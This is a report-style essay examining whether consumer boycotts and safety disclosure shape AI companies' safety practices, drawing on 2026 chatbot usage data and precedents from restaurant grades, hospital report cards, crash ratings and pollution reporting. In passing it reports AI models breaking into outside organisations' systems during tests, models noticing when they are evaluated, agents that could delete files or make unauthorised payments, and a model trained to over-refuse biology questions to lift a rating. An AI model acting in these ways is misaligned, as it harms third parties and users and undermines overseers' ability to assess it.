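Claude kept much of its new audience, but ChatGPT's worldwide audience grew too. The table compares figures from around the time of the protest with those from September. The website figures come from Similarweb, as reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026) and El Destape's *¿ChatGPT o Gemini?* (2026). The app figures come from the analytics firm Apptopia, as reported in Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*.

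| Measure | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | Over 900 million (early March) | 1.2 billion |
| Monthly visits to ChatGPT's website | 5.35 billion (February) | 5.90 billion |
| Monthly visits to Claude's website | 290 million (February) | 1.00 billion |
| ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot-app users | 41.8% (January) | 30.7% |
| Claude's share of daily US chatbot-app users | 1.4% (January) | 14.9% |
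| Claude's monthly US app downloads | 7.42 million (March) | 3.26 million |

ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users in roughly 200 days, an average of 1.5 million a day. At that rate, it would have replaced the 2.5 million people the organisers counted in less than two days.

The American figures are worse for OpenAI, but its decline there began before the boycott. Apptopia's monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), shows ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market falling from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Barrientos, in *Anthropic's Claude Hits #1 as ChatGPT Boycott Claims First Major Tech Scalp*, blames the boycott for this fall, but these figures predate QuitGPT. ChatGPT lost 3% to 4% of its remaining share each month that year, and continued at about the same rate from January to September 2026. Apptopia gives two different figures for January 2026, probably because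 it later added Meta's chatbot to the comparison. If the protest sped up the decline, the effect is too small to see in these numbers.

Claude's jump in March is harder to explain without news of the dispute. Apptopia's April brief reports that Claude's daily US users rose 167% in one month, while the whole market grew 5%. Better products rarely attract users that quickly. But the dispute may have worked partly as advertising. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in a survey the week before the dispute came to a head, only 6% of American adults said they ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Some people who downloaded Claude in March may have been curious about an app they had just heard of.

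Many of the protesting users don't seem to have left ChatGPT. In Apptopia's June brief, *Gen AI Chatbots*, Blacker (2026) found that 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, and concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. Apptopia's July brief qualifies this a little, finding that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following 30 days. In the other pairs of apps it studied, people who tried a rival then spent more time in their old app.

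Claude's share of daily US app users went from about 4% in February to 10% in March and roughly 17% in May, so more than half of the gain came after the month of the protest. New models, coding tools, sales to businesses and a feature for importing a user's saved "memory" from another chatbot all help explain the later growth. Logins through company accounts, a rough proxy for business use, have grown about fourfold since March, according to Similarweb.

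By summer, Claude was adding new US subscribers more slowly and losing existing ones faster, according to data from the research firm YipitData described in Asianet Newsable's *a16z report*. ChatGPT still had three times as many paying US consumers as Claude. In the third quarter, ChatGPT became the highest-earning app in the world for the first time, according to the Taiwanese report *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026).

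There seems to be no public figure for how many subscribers cancelled over the Pentagon deal or how many of them later came back, though OpenAI could work out both from its own records. The protest clearly helped Claude, but without those numbers nobody outside OpenAI can say how much it hurt ChatGPT.

### A reaction to the news, not to the frameworks

Four days before Claude reached first place, Anthropic had replaced its unconditional promise to pause with a conditional one. Anyone comparing the companies' safety frameworks that week to choose between them would have found Anthropic's newly weakened. The change made no visible difference. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are not among the risks in either company's framework.

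*Pathways to AGI* takes a more favourable view, that the surge in Claude users suggests Anthropic's safety mission and commercial interests may fit together better than its critics assumed. Anthropic did give up government business for its position, so it was reasonable for users to reward it. But they rewarded a stand that was in the headlines, and in the same week the company dropped a less well-known commitment without any obvious penalty. A company could learn from this to take more care over conflicts that make the news than over its safety framework.

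Customers also had less work to do than usual, because the news coverage named two companies and described one decision in terms anyone could understand. The alternative was free to download that day. Model reports contain nothing that customers can compare as easily.

### When the models broke into other companies

The break-ins of summer 2026 were much more relevant to safety frameworks. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It disclosed a fourth case in September. If people choose chatbots by how well companies control dangerous models, these incidents should have had some effect on use.

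Usage fell in places, but the pattern doesn't fit the incidents very well. Claude's daily US app users dropped 7.0% in August, the first full month after Anthropic's disclosure, according to the September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). But they had already passed their peak in June, and daily users of US chatbot apps as a group had been falling since May. YipitData found that ChatGPT regained momentum after OpenAI released new products in July, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. A Russian report, *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), says ChatGPT's monthly visits across its website and apps had reached a record 61.35 billion by September. On 29 September, OpenAI cited its 1.2 billion weekly users.

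Claude's US downloads also recovered, reaching about 4 million in October, the most since June, according to Head Topics' *Apptopiaデータ分析：Claude利用者でMuse併用率高く、相乗効果確認* (2026). The fourth disclosure had come the month before, as had a public call for a boycott. On 9 September, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that the leading developers had no serious plan for the risks, and that people should boycott generative AI until developers could make it trustworthy. That asks much more of users than switching from ChatGPT to Claude.

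Some customers may have left over the break-ins without visibly affecting these totals, because a company that gains more than a million users a day could lose tens of thousands and still report growth. But nothing like the weekend of 28 February happened.

Several differences between the two episodes could explain this. In February one company seemed to behave well and the other badly, but by September both had let models break into other people's systems. The direct victims were organisations, so most subscribers had no personal loss to be angry about. The incidents were also more technical than a dispute over surveillance. People had strong feelings about AI that summer, but Apptopia's discussion of a possible backlash is mainly about data centres, which a Gallup poll found 71% of Americans didn't want in their area.

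Companies pay attention to public opinion. Apptopia cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's investor prospectus will list public hostility to its product and to data centres as a business risk. This risk could make Anthropic more cautious about its reputation, but the company might just as easily respond with better advertising.

### What makes leaving hard

Cancelling ChatGPT is quick, but avoiding a particular company's AI can be much harder. Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) notes that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, where users may not know whose model it is. Google can steer people to Gemini through Android and its search engine, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (2026)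 reports that Meta reached 1.2 billion monthly users of its AI by putting it inside Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. Someone who wants to boycott Meta over its safety record might have to leave a family group chat.

At work, the employer usually chooses which AI app people use. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July, so people can abandon an AI app when they want to. Microsoft then merged the consumer app into its Copilot app for businesses, whose users mostly have no subscription of their own to cancel.

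Saved history is a smaller obstacle to leaving ChatGPT than it used to be. Long-term users have told ChatGPT about their jobs, their families and how they like their answers. They could lose this by leaving, but they can export their old conversations, and Claude's memory import carries over some of what ChatGPT stored about them. Habit may be a bigger obstacle. According to Apptopia, 86% of American chatbot-app users regularly used only one such app in the second quarter of 2026.

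The customers with the most financial leverage may also find it hardest to leave. The top 10% of spenders account for about half of consumer spending on AI, and they pay disproportionately for coding and other work tools, so they would have to rearrange their work around a different model. Free users have a little more leverage than they once did because ChatGPT now shows ads, and OpenAI loses some revenue when they leave. Ads appeared in 26% of ChatGPT's US desktop chats in June, up from 14% in May.

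Even determined customers may not find a much safer alternative. QuitGPT recommended Gemini, but Google DeepMind scored below OpenAI in both SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's. Neither set of ratings includes Perplexity. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in both, but its models, too, had broken into outside systems.

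## When does disclosure to buyers make products safer?

Many users left ChatGPT over a Pentagon contract, but no comparable number left after the summer's break-ins. Economic theory helps explain the difference. There is also a good deal of evidence on how buyers use safety information, because governments and rating bodies have published it for decades about restaurants, hospitals, factories and cars. Buyers respond best when the information concerns their own safety and they see it while choosing. AI safety frameworks mostly concern other people's safety, and few buyers see them.

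### What goes wrong when buyers can't see quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to explain the basic problem. Sellers know whether their car is good, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. Owners of good cars can't get what their cars are worth, so some keep them, which lowers the average quality of those for sale.

Suppose, to put his example in dollars, that used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars in that group won't sell either, and the average value to buyers falls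 to about $563. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

The chatbot market hasn't collapsed like this, because subscribers can see whether a chatbot writes well or fixes their code. But the same pressure applies to the parts they can't see. A company can't charge more for costlier safeguards if subscribers can't tell them apart from a competitor's cheaper ones.

Using the product doesn't help much either. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. After a mechanic replaces a part, for example, a driver knows that the car runs, but not whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

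Protection against catastrophic misuse is an extreme credence good, meaning that customers can hardly judge its quality even after years of use. Suppose one company's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a more careful company's have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance of a clean record after ten years is 99.0% for the first company and 99.9% for the second, so customers could learn almost nothing from a clean record about which company was more careful.

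Sellers can also reassure buyers through brands and warranties. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, points out that warranties are uncommon for professional services because customers have trouble judging the service even after receiving it. A refund also wouldn't be much use to customers if an AI model helped cause a pandemic.

### Why silence should give a careless company away

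In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that good sellers would solve this problem without legal intervention. Five AI companies might have safety practices worth $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 a month to a subscriber who knows about them. If all five stay silent, subscribers will pay each a premium of $6, the average.

The $10 company gains by proving how good it is. Subscribers then know that the four silent companies average only $5, so the $8 company has a reason to disclose too. That lowers the average of the silent companies to $4, so the $6 company discloses, and then the $4 company does the same. Only the worst company has nothing to gain from disclosure, and subscribers can identify it by its silence.

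Economists call this process unravelling. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions it needs, and several don't hold for AI companies and their customers.

Subscribers have to be able to trust what a company discloses. If the $2 company can publish the same impressive framework as the $10 company, a framework proves nothing. Outsiders can't rule this out while the companies run most of the decisive tests themselves.

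Disclosure also has to cost nothing. Suppose that proving its record costs each company $1.50 per subscriber per month, perhaps because it has to pay auditors. The $6 company still discloses, because it keeps $4.50 and would get only $4 by staying silent. The $4 company would keep only $2.50 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, like the worst company, and collects $3. Legal risk can add to the cost. California, for example, used OpenAI's own reports against it in court.

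The argument also assumes that a seller knows the quality of its product. AI companies often don't know what their models can do, so a company that publishes nothing may have alarming results or no results at all. Mandatory disclosure can make this worse. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that a company may look for less if it has to publish whatever it finds. For example, a drug company might cut back on studies of side effects. An AI company could similarly skip a test if it might not want to publish the result.

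Buyers have to notice when a seller doesn't disclose something and assume the worst, and even restaurant customers don't seem to do this reliably. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to have their hygiene grades posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post it. The researchers' preferred explanation is that some very good restaurants don't post their grades to show that they don't need to prove themselves.

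An AI company's silence is at least as hard to interpret. Most customers wouldn't notice that Mistral still had no safety framework, and those who did might reasonably wonder whether the company was careless or just thought its models too weak to need one.

The theory also assumes that buyers will pay something for every improvement in quality. If subscribers would pay nothing for the five companies' safety practices, the company with the best practices would gain nothing by proving it, and the process would never start. Disclosure might even hurt the whole industry. Cigarette makers all avoided talking about long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful, because the subject could put people off smoking. A company that explains in detail how its model could help someone make a pathogen may likewise put readers off chatbots in general.

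### Whose safety is the customer buying?

Someone who worries that a chatbot will give them bad medical advice or leak their conversations has a selfish reason to switch to a safer one. Switching immediately lowers their own risk, whatever other customers do. Privacy labels on apps appeal to the same kind of interest.

An AI-assisted attack is an external harm, because it mostly falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. If a subscriber leaves a careless company, an attacker can still use its model. Cancelling therefore protects the subscriber from such attacks only to the tiny extent that it changes the company's behaviour.

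Invented numbers can illustrate how little a subscriber gains from their own threat to leave. Suppose better safeguards at one company would lower every American's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and each person values this at $100. (That is $10 million per life saved, roughly the figure American regulators use.) For 330 million people, the safeguards would be worth $33 billion a year. Suppose also that the company would adopt them if all 50 million of its subscribers threatened to leave, and that each threat contributes equally. Each threat would then be worth $660 a year to the country, of which $0.000002 would go to the person who made it.

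Frameworks mostly cover this kind of danger, but some of the measures in them also protect customers. An AI agent that ignores its instructions could delete a customer's files or make payments without permission, so safeguards against misaligned behaviour have some private value. Business buyers have the most to gain from these safeguards because they give agents access to their systems.

Protecting outsiders can also make a product worse for the person paying. A biology teacher may lose patience with a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions about viruses. Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise make answers faster or cheaper. Customers who judge only by their own experience could reward the company with the weakest safeguards.

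### Customers who pay for ethical reasons

One objection is that people aren't this selfish. Many pay extra for free-range eggs or Fair Trade coffee, and they vote in elections that one vote won't decide. Stephanie Tully and Russell Winer combined more than 80 studies in *The Role of the Beneficiary in Willingness to Pay for Socially Responsible Products* (2014). On average, 60% of participants were willing to pay extra for such products, and the average premium was 16.8%, which would be $3.36 a month on a $20 subscription. Many of the studies asked hypothetical questions, so the true figures are probably lower.

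In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira put either a Fair Trade label or a meaningless one on coffee in 26 American supermarkets. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two most popular bulk coffees by almost 10%. When the researchers then raised prices, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by about 30% after a 9% increase. Some customers will pay more for an ethical product, but others will buy it only at the usual price.

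Whether this is enough for an AI company depends on what its safeguards cost. Suppose they cost $600 million a year and each subscriber brings in $240 a year. Sales alone will cover that cost only if the safeguards attract or retain $600 million / $240 = 2.5 million subscribers the company would not otherwise have. For a company with 50 million subscribers, that is 5%.

If half of the $240 goes on the computing needed to serve each subscriber, the company needs to keep 5 million subscribers, or 10%. It could instead raise its price by $1 a month, or 5%, which would bring in $600 million if nobody cancelled. In the coffee experiment, buyers of the expensive brand tolerated an increase of more than 5%, but buyers of the cheap brand didn't.

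I doubt that a safety label would attract buyers as well as the Fair Trade label does. If it did, it would add 5 million subscribers, and their revenue would cover the cost of the safeguards. Fair Trade coffee sits on the shelf beside similar coffees, so shoppers can easily switch to it. The label comes from an outside organisation that many of them already trust, and they can picture the farmers it helps. Chatbots differ much more in quality, and nobody can identify the people whom a safeguard saved. Even for the heavily publicised ChatGPT boycott, nobody has shown anywhere near 2.5 million cancellations.

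A company needs to retain far fewer customers to recover the cost of a cheaper measure. A safeguard that costs $24 million a year pays for itself if it keeps 100,000 subscribers, or 0.2% of the total, from leaving. Consumer pressure is therefore more likely to make a company publish a clearer report or fix an embarrassing flaw than delay a profitable model.

### Restaurant grades and the customer's own stomach

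Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without posting the results where diners would see them. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county voted for grade cards that restaurants would display in their windows, and inspectors began issuing them in January 1998.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants. Some cities in the county made the cards compulsory later than others, which helped separate the effect of the cards from general trends.

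Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their hygiene scores made no difference to their revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5% because of the cards. Inspectors might have become more generous, so the researchers also checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20%.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader later challenged the health finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), which extended the hospital data from five years to 26. A major salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards existed, so illness was already falling from an unusual peak. It also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. When the researchers compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and corrected the statistical model,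 the estimated effect of compulsory cards was about zero. The estimate is imprecise, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirm that the fall in illness is pronounced when they compare Los Angeles with central and northern California, but insignificant when they use the rest of Southern California instead. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, for example if restaurant chains raised standards at all their branches. But Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and scores. There is therefore good evidence that diners reacted and scores rose, but much weaker evidence that fewer people fell ill.

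Scores can also rise because of how inspectors grade. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

Hygiene scores seem to have far more effect on the page where people choose a restaurant than in a government file. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on a project with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put the scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. When the researchers added a prominent warning for the worst restaurants, intentions fell by another 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one.

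### When a better score hides worse safety

Hospital report cards are a cautionary example of how sellers respond to published scores. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. Pennsylvania followed in 1992, and both states soon published figures for individual surgeons.

A surgeon can improve such a score by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of death and ten very sick ones with a 20% risk, for an expected death rate of 3.8%. If the surgeon refuses the ten sick patients, the rate falls to 2%, although no patient is safer. The states adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see signs of danger that the data didn't capture.

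*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records of elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. It compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

The report cards increased the share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. All of the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients did worse, with readmissions for heart failure rising by about 2.3 points from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending also rose. In a survey the researchers cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had started accepting only healthier candidates.

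Patients also gained something, because more of the sickest went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. The people the cards graded reacted most strongly to them.

AI companies would have similar opportunities. If a rating body graded models on how often they refuse dangerous biology questions, a company could train its model to refuse almost every biology question. Its score would go up, but students and doctors would get less help, and a skilled attacker might still get around the refusals. A fair rating would also have to count refusals of harmless requests.

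Crash ratings have a better record. The US government has tested cars for consumers since the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, runs its own tests. The institute found that drivers of vehicles rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Careful drivers may choose safer cars, which could explain some of the difference. But manufacturers did redesign their cars, and good ratings went from rare to normal. It is harder to tell how many buyers the ratings swayed, since manufacturers make these improvements before a car goes on sale.

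Carmakers improved what the crash test measured. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all done well on the driver's side. Only one did equally well. The institute then started rating the passenger's side too. It could close the gap because it designs and runs the tests, whereas each AI company chooses most of its own tests.

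Disclosure can also help bring about a legal minimum. A 2000 law required the US government to publish ratings of how easily vehicles roll over, and Dranove and Jin credit those ratings with encouraging Congress to require minimum safety standards for rollovers in 2005. Those standards gave some protection even to buyers who had never looked at a rating.

### Factories, SUVs and the people next door

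Most crash ratings tell buyers how well a car protects the people inside it, so they may do little for pedestrians or people in other cars. Michelle White estimated in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004) that for each fatal crash that people avoided by driving large vehicles, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes happened to others. A family can buy an SUV for good reasons and still make the roads more dangerous overall. A chatbot customer who prefers weaker safeguards can also put others at risk, but the SUV buyer at least gets some safety from the choice.

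The Toxics Release Inventory is the closest parallel to disclosure about catastrophic AI risk, because the people in danger live near a factory and may never buy its products. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India. American factories have to report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures.

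James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first released the data. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen showed in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Some managers acted before the public had seen any national data. In 1988, Monsanto, a chemical company, promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%.

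Reported releases fell by nearly half over the next decade or so. But other environmental laws were also getting stricter, and some of the reported reduction wasn't real. Factories don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a certain amount. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories that dropped below this limit and stopped reporting. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors, which didn't always show the large drops the companies had claimed.

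Pollution probably did fall, though by less than the inventory suggests. Customers seem to have had little effect on it. Disclosure can evidently work when the danger falls on people other than the buyers, but in this case the pressure came mainly from investors, the press and managers who didn't want their companies to top a list of polluters.

The inventory also made factories easy to compare. They all reported in pounds, so a journalist could rank them in an afternoon. Pounds are a crude measure, since some chemicals can be far more dangerous per pound than others, but AI companies' safety frameworks don't allow even a crude ranking.

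### A checklist for safety frameworks

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 15 American disclosure policies and three international ones to find out why some worked and others failed. They concluded that a policy works only if it gives people facts they want, at a time and place and in a form that lets them act. The information has to become part of decisions that people already make. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, add that buyers have to use the information when they choose, and companies have to use it when they decide what to change.

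The authors also found that disclosure policies tend to get weaker over time. In those that got stronger, organised groups spoke for the people who used the information, at least some of the companies that disclosed benefited, and people could understand the content. The table turns these findings into a checklist.

| Condition | Do AI safety frameworks meet it? |
|---|---|
| It contains facts that buyers want | Partly. Frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks, but many users care more about privacy, bad advice and children's safety |
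| Buyers see it when they choose | No. Companies can put it on a web page that subscribers never visit |
| Buyers can understand it and act on it | Mostly not. Frameworks are long and technical, and companies define their thresholds differently |
| It is accurate | Partly. California can demand internal records, but companies still run and judge most of the tests |
| Companies change their decisions when buyers react | Rarely visible. Companies use frameworks in decisions about releases, but a cancellation doesn't tell them which safeguard a customer wanted |
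| Organised groups speak for the users | Partly. Watchdogs and rating bodies read the frameworks, but mostly on behalf of the public rather than subscribers |
| Some companies gain from disclosing | Partly. Anthropic has a reputation to protect, but open companies also give critics and prosecutors more material |
| The rules keep up with loopholes | Mostly not. Companies write their own frameworks and can revise them, although Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 |

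The checklist is unproven. Ho and colleagues point out that *Full Disclosure* treats the Los Angeles restaurant grades as the model of a successful policy, and the health benefits of those grades are now in doubt. The results on revenue and the Yelp study still support the advice about timing and simplicity, because both measure what customers did rather than whether they became ill.

A government could meet some of these conditions fairly cheaply by requiring a standard safety grade on the page where people subscribe, much as Los Angeles did with hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Someone would still have to produce a grade that measured the danger to people who never open the app, and enough customers would have to be willing to pay for those people's safety.

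## Who else acts on the disclosures, and could they act for consumers?

Few consumers will read a safety framework, but several other groups do, and some can put pressure on the company. Business buyers can withhold large contracts, investors can withhold money, and employees can quit or speak out. Journalists and watchdog groups have less direct power, but they can embarrass a company publicly. These groups don't always press for what a safety-minded customer would want.

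### Business buyers

Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. A $100,000 account brings in about as much as 417 people paying $20 a month. Buyers of this size can expect answers to their questions. eWeek recommends asking for current test results, any independent tests, procedures for incidents, monitoring after release, and an explanation of any material change to safety commitments.

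The last request could be powerful. In February 2026 it would have made Anthropic justify, to a buyer who could withhold a contract, dropping its unconditional pause commitment. But there seems to be no public case of a company strengthening its framework because a business buyer asked, though such cases may have gone unreported because these contracts are usually confidential.

In the best-documented case, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude rather than more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that, in the lawsuit that followed, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

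Governments could also use their buying power through general procurement rules. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-26-04, to ask sellers of large language models for an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. A model report would satisfy the request for a card. However, the memorandum's purpose is to keep ideological bias out of government AI, and its basic list doesn't include a safety framework. The government could easily add one. A European rule that asked sellers for a framework would give Mistral, which still has none, a commercial reason to write one.

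### Investors and insurers

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. It contains 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's text on risks would take about 4 hours 40 minutes to read at 250 words per minute.

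Some of what AI companies tell investors is franker than their safety frameworks. Anthropic tells investors that its models may notice when they are being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". But Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* points out that the company doesn't say how much it spends on safety. Anthropic had separately said that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work during a sample week in July.

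The warnings didn't put investors off. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the price to $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold 980 million shares instead of 825 million. Index funds don't weigh such warnings at all, because they automatically buy the companies in a stock index. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds will account for up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

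Anthropic investors who do object can't do much. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, who control 50.1% of the votes through a special share, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to companies such as Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft. Several of these sell chips or computing power, so they have a direct interest in Anthropic building more and larger models.

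American shareholders have one legal advantage over customers. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the company's filing, generally without having to prove that they relied on it. A subscriber who sues over a false safety claim has to prove reliance. Anthropic therefore has a stronger legal reason to be accurate in its prospectus than in its safety framework.

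Customers can't yet compare this prospectus with OpenAI's. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, Fortune (2026) reported, and has since postponed its listing to 2027. In a private document for an earlier funding round, OpenAI named lawsuits, geopolitics and its dependence on Microsoft as threats to its business, according to Oninvest, citing CNBC.

In theory, insurers could reward a company for protecting strangers. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage for which it would be liable. A fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, the premium would fall to $10 million, saving the company $90 million a year.

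Full cover may not be available, though. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. If insurers would pay only the first $1 billion, the same safeguards would save the company just $900,000 a year. Some insurers may also exclude AI liabilities from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so. No insurer seems to have publicly tied a developer's premium to its safety framework.

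### Employees

Staff can see whether a company follows its own framework, which outsiders mostly can't. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and launched its GPT-4o model five months later. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported employees' complaints that the company had squeezed safety testing into a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the full model report in August, about three months after the launch.

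The complaints don't seem to have gotten testers more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to run tests that had previously taken months. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra in 2026.

SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. But company culture can still keep people quiet, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found at Meta.

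Share ownership complicates employees' role. Anthropic's staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and Khaleej Times expects the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires. A long pause in development could cost them a lot of money. But they also have more formal power than any customer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic downplays the danger to investors and won't slow down on its own.

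### Journalists and watchdog groups

Journalists and campaigners have no contract to cancel, so they depend on other people reacting to what they find. Fortune, for example, reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google published the card about three weeks after the release. The delay led British lawmakers to question Google about its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). In August 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

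Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November and published a safety report at the same time. This was an improvement for anyone who wanted to read about the model before using it. But Google also knew that, starting in January, California would require a report at release, so the change can't be attributed to the letter alone. Earlier publication also doesn't show that Google tested the model more thoroughly.

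Watchdogs can also sue. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic has warned investors that opponents may use its statements about AI risk against it in litigation. Like California's case against OpenAI, such a lawsuit could discourage candid disclosure.

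### How companies respond to being rated

Stanford's transparency index is the best record of what happens after a bad score, because it rated some of the same companies twice on the same 100 indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that all eight developers rated in both October 2023 and May 2024 improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one.

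AI21 Labs gained 50 points with the same model, Jurassic-2, so the rise came from what the company revealed and from the switch to company-submitted reports. Information that companies first released during the 2024 scoring accounted for 14.2 points of the 58-point average. Without it, the average would have been about 44, 7 points above the 2023 figure. Some of those 7 points could come from companies knowing better than outsiders where to find their own documents, and from changes in which companies took part.

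Developers made little progress on disclosing how well their safeguards work, and earned only 31% of the available points for measures that limit a model's risks. The six newly rated companies averaged only one point less than the eight that Stanford had rated before, which suggests that the request for a report mattered more than the embarrassment of an earlier low score.

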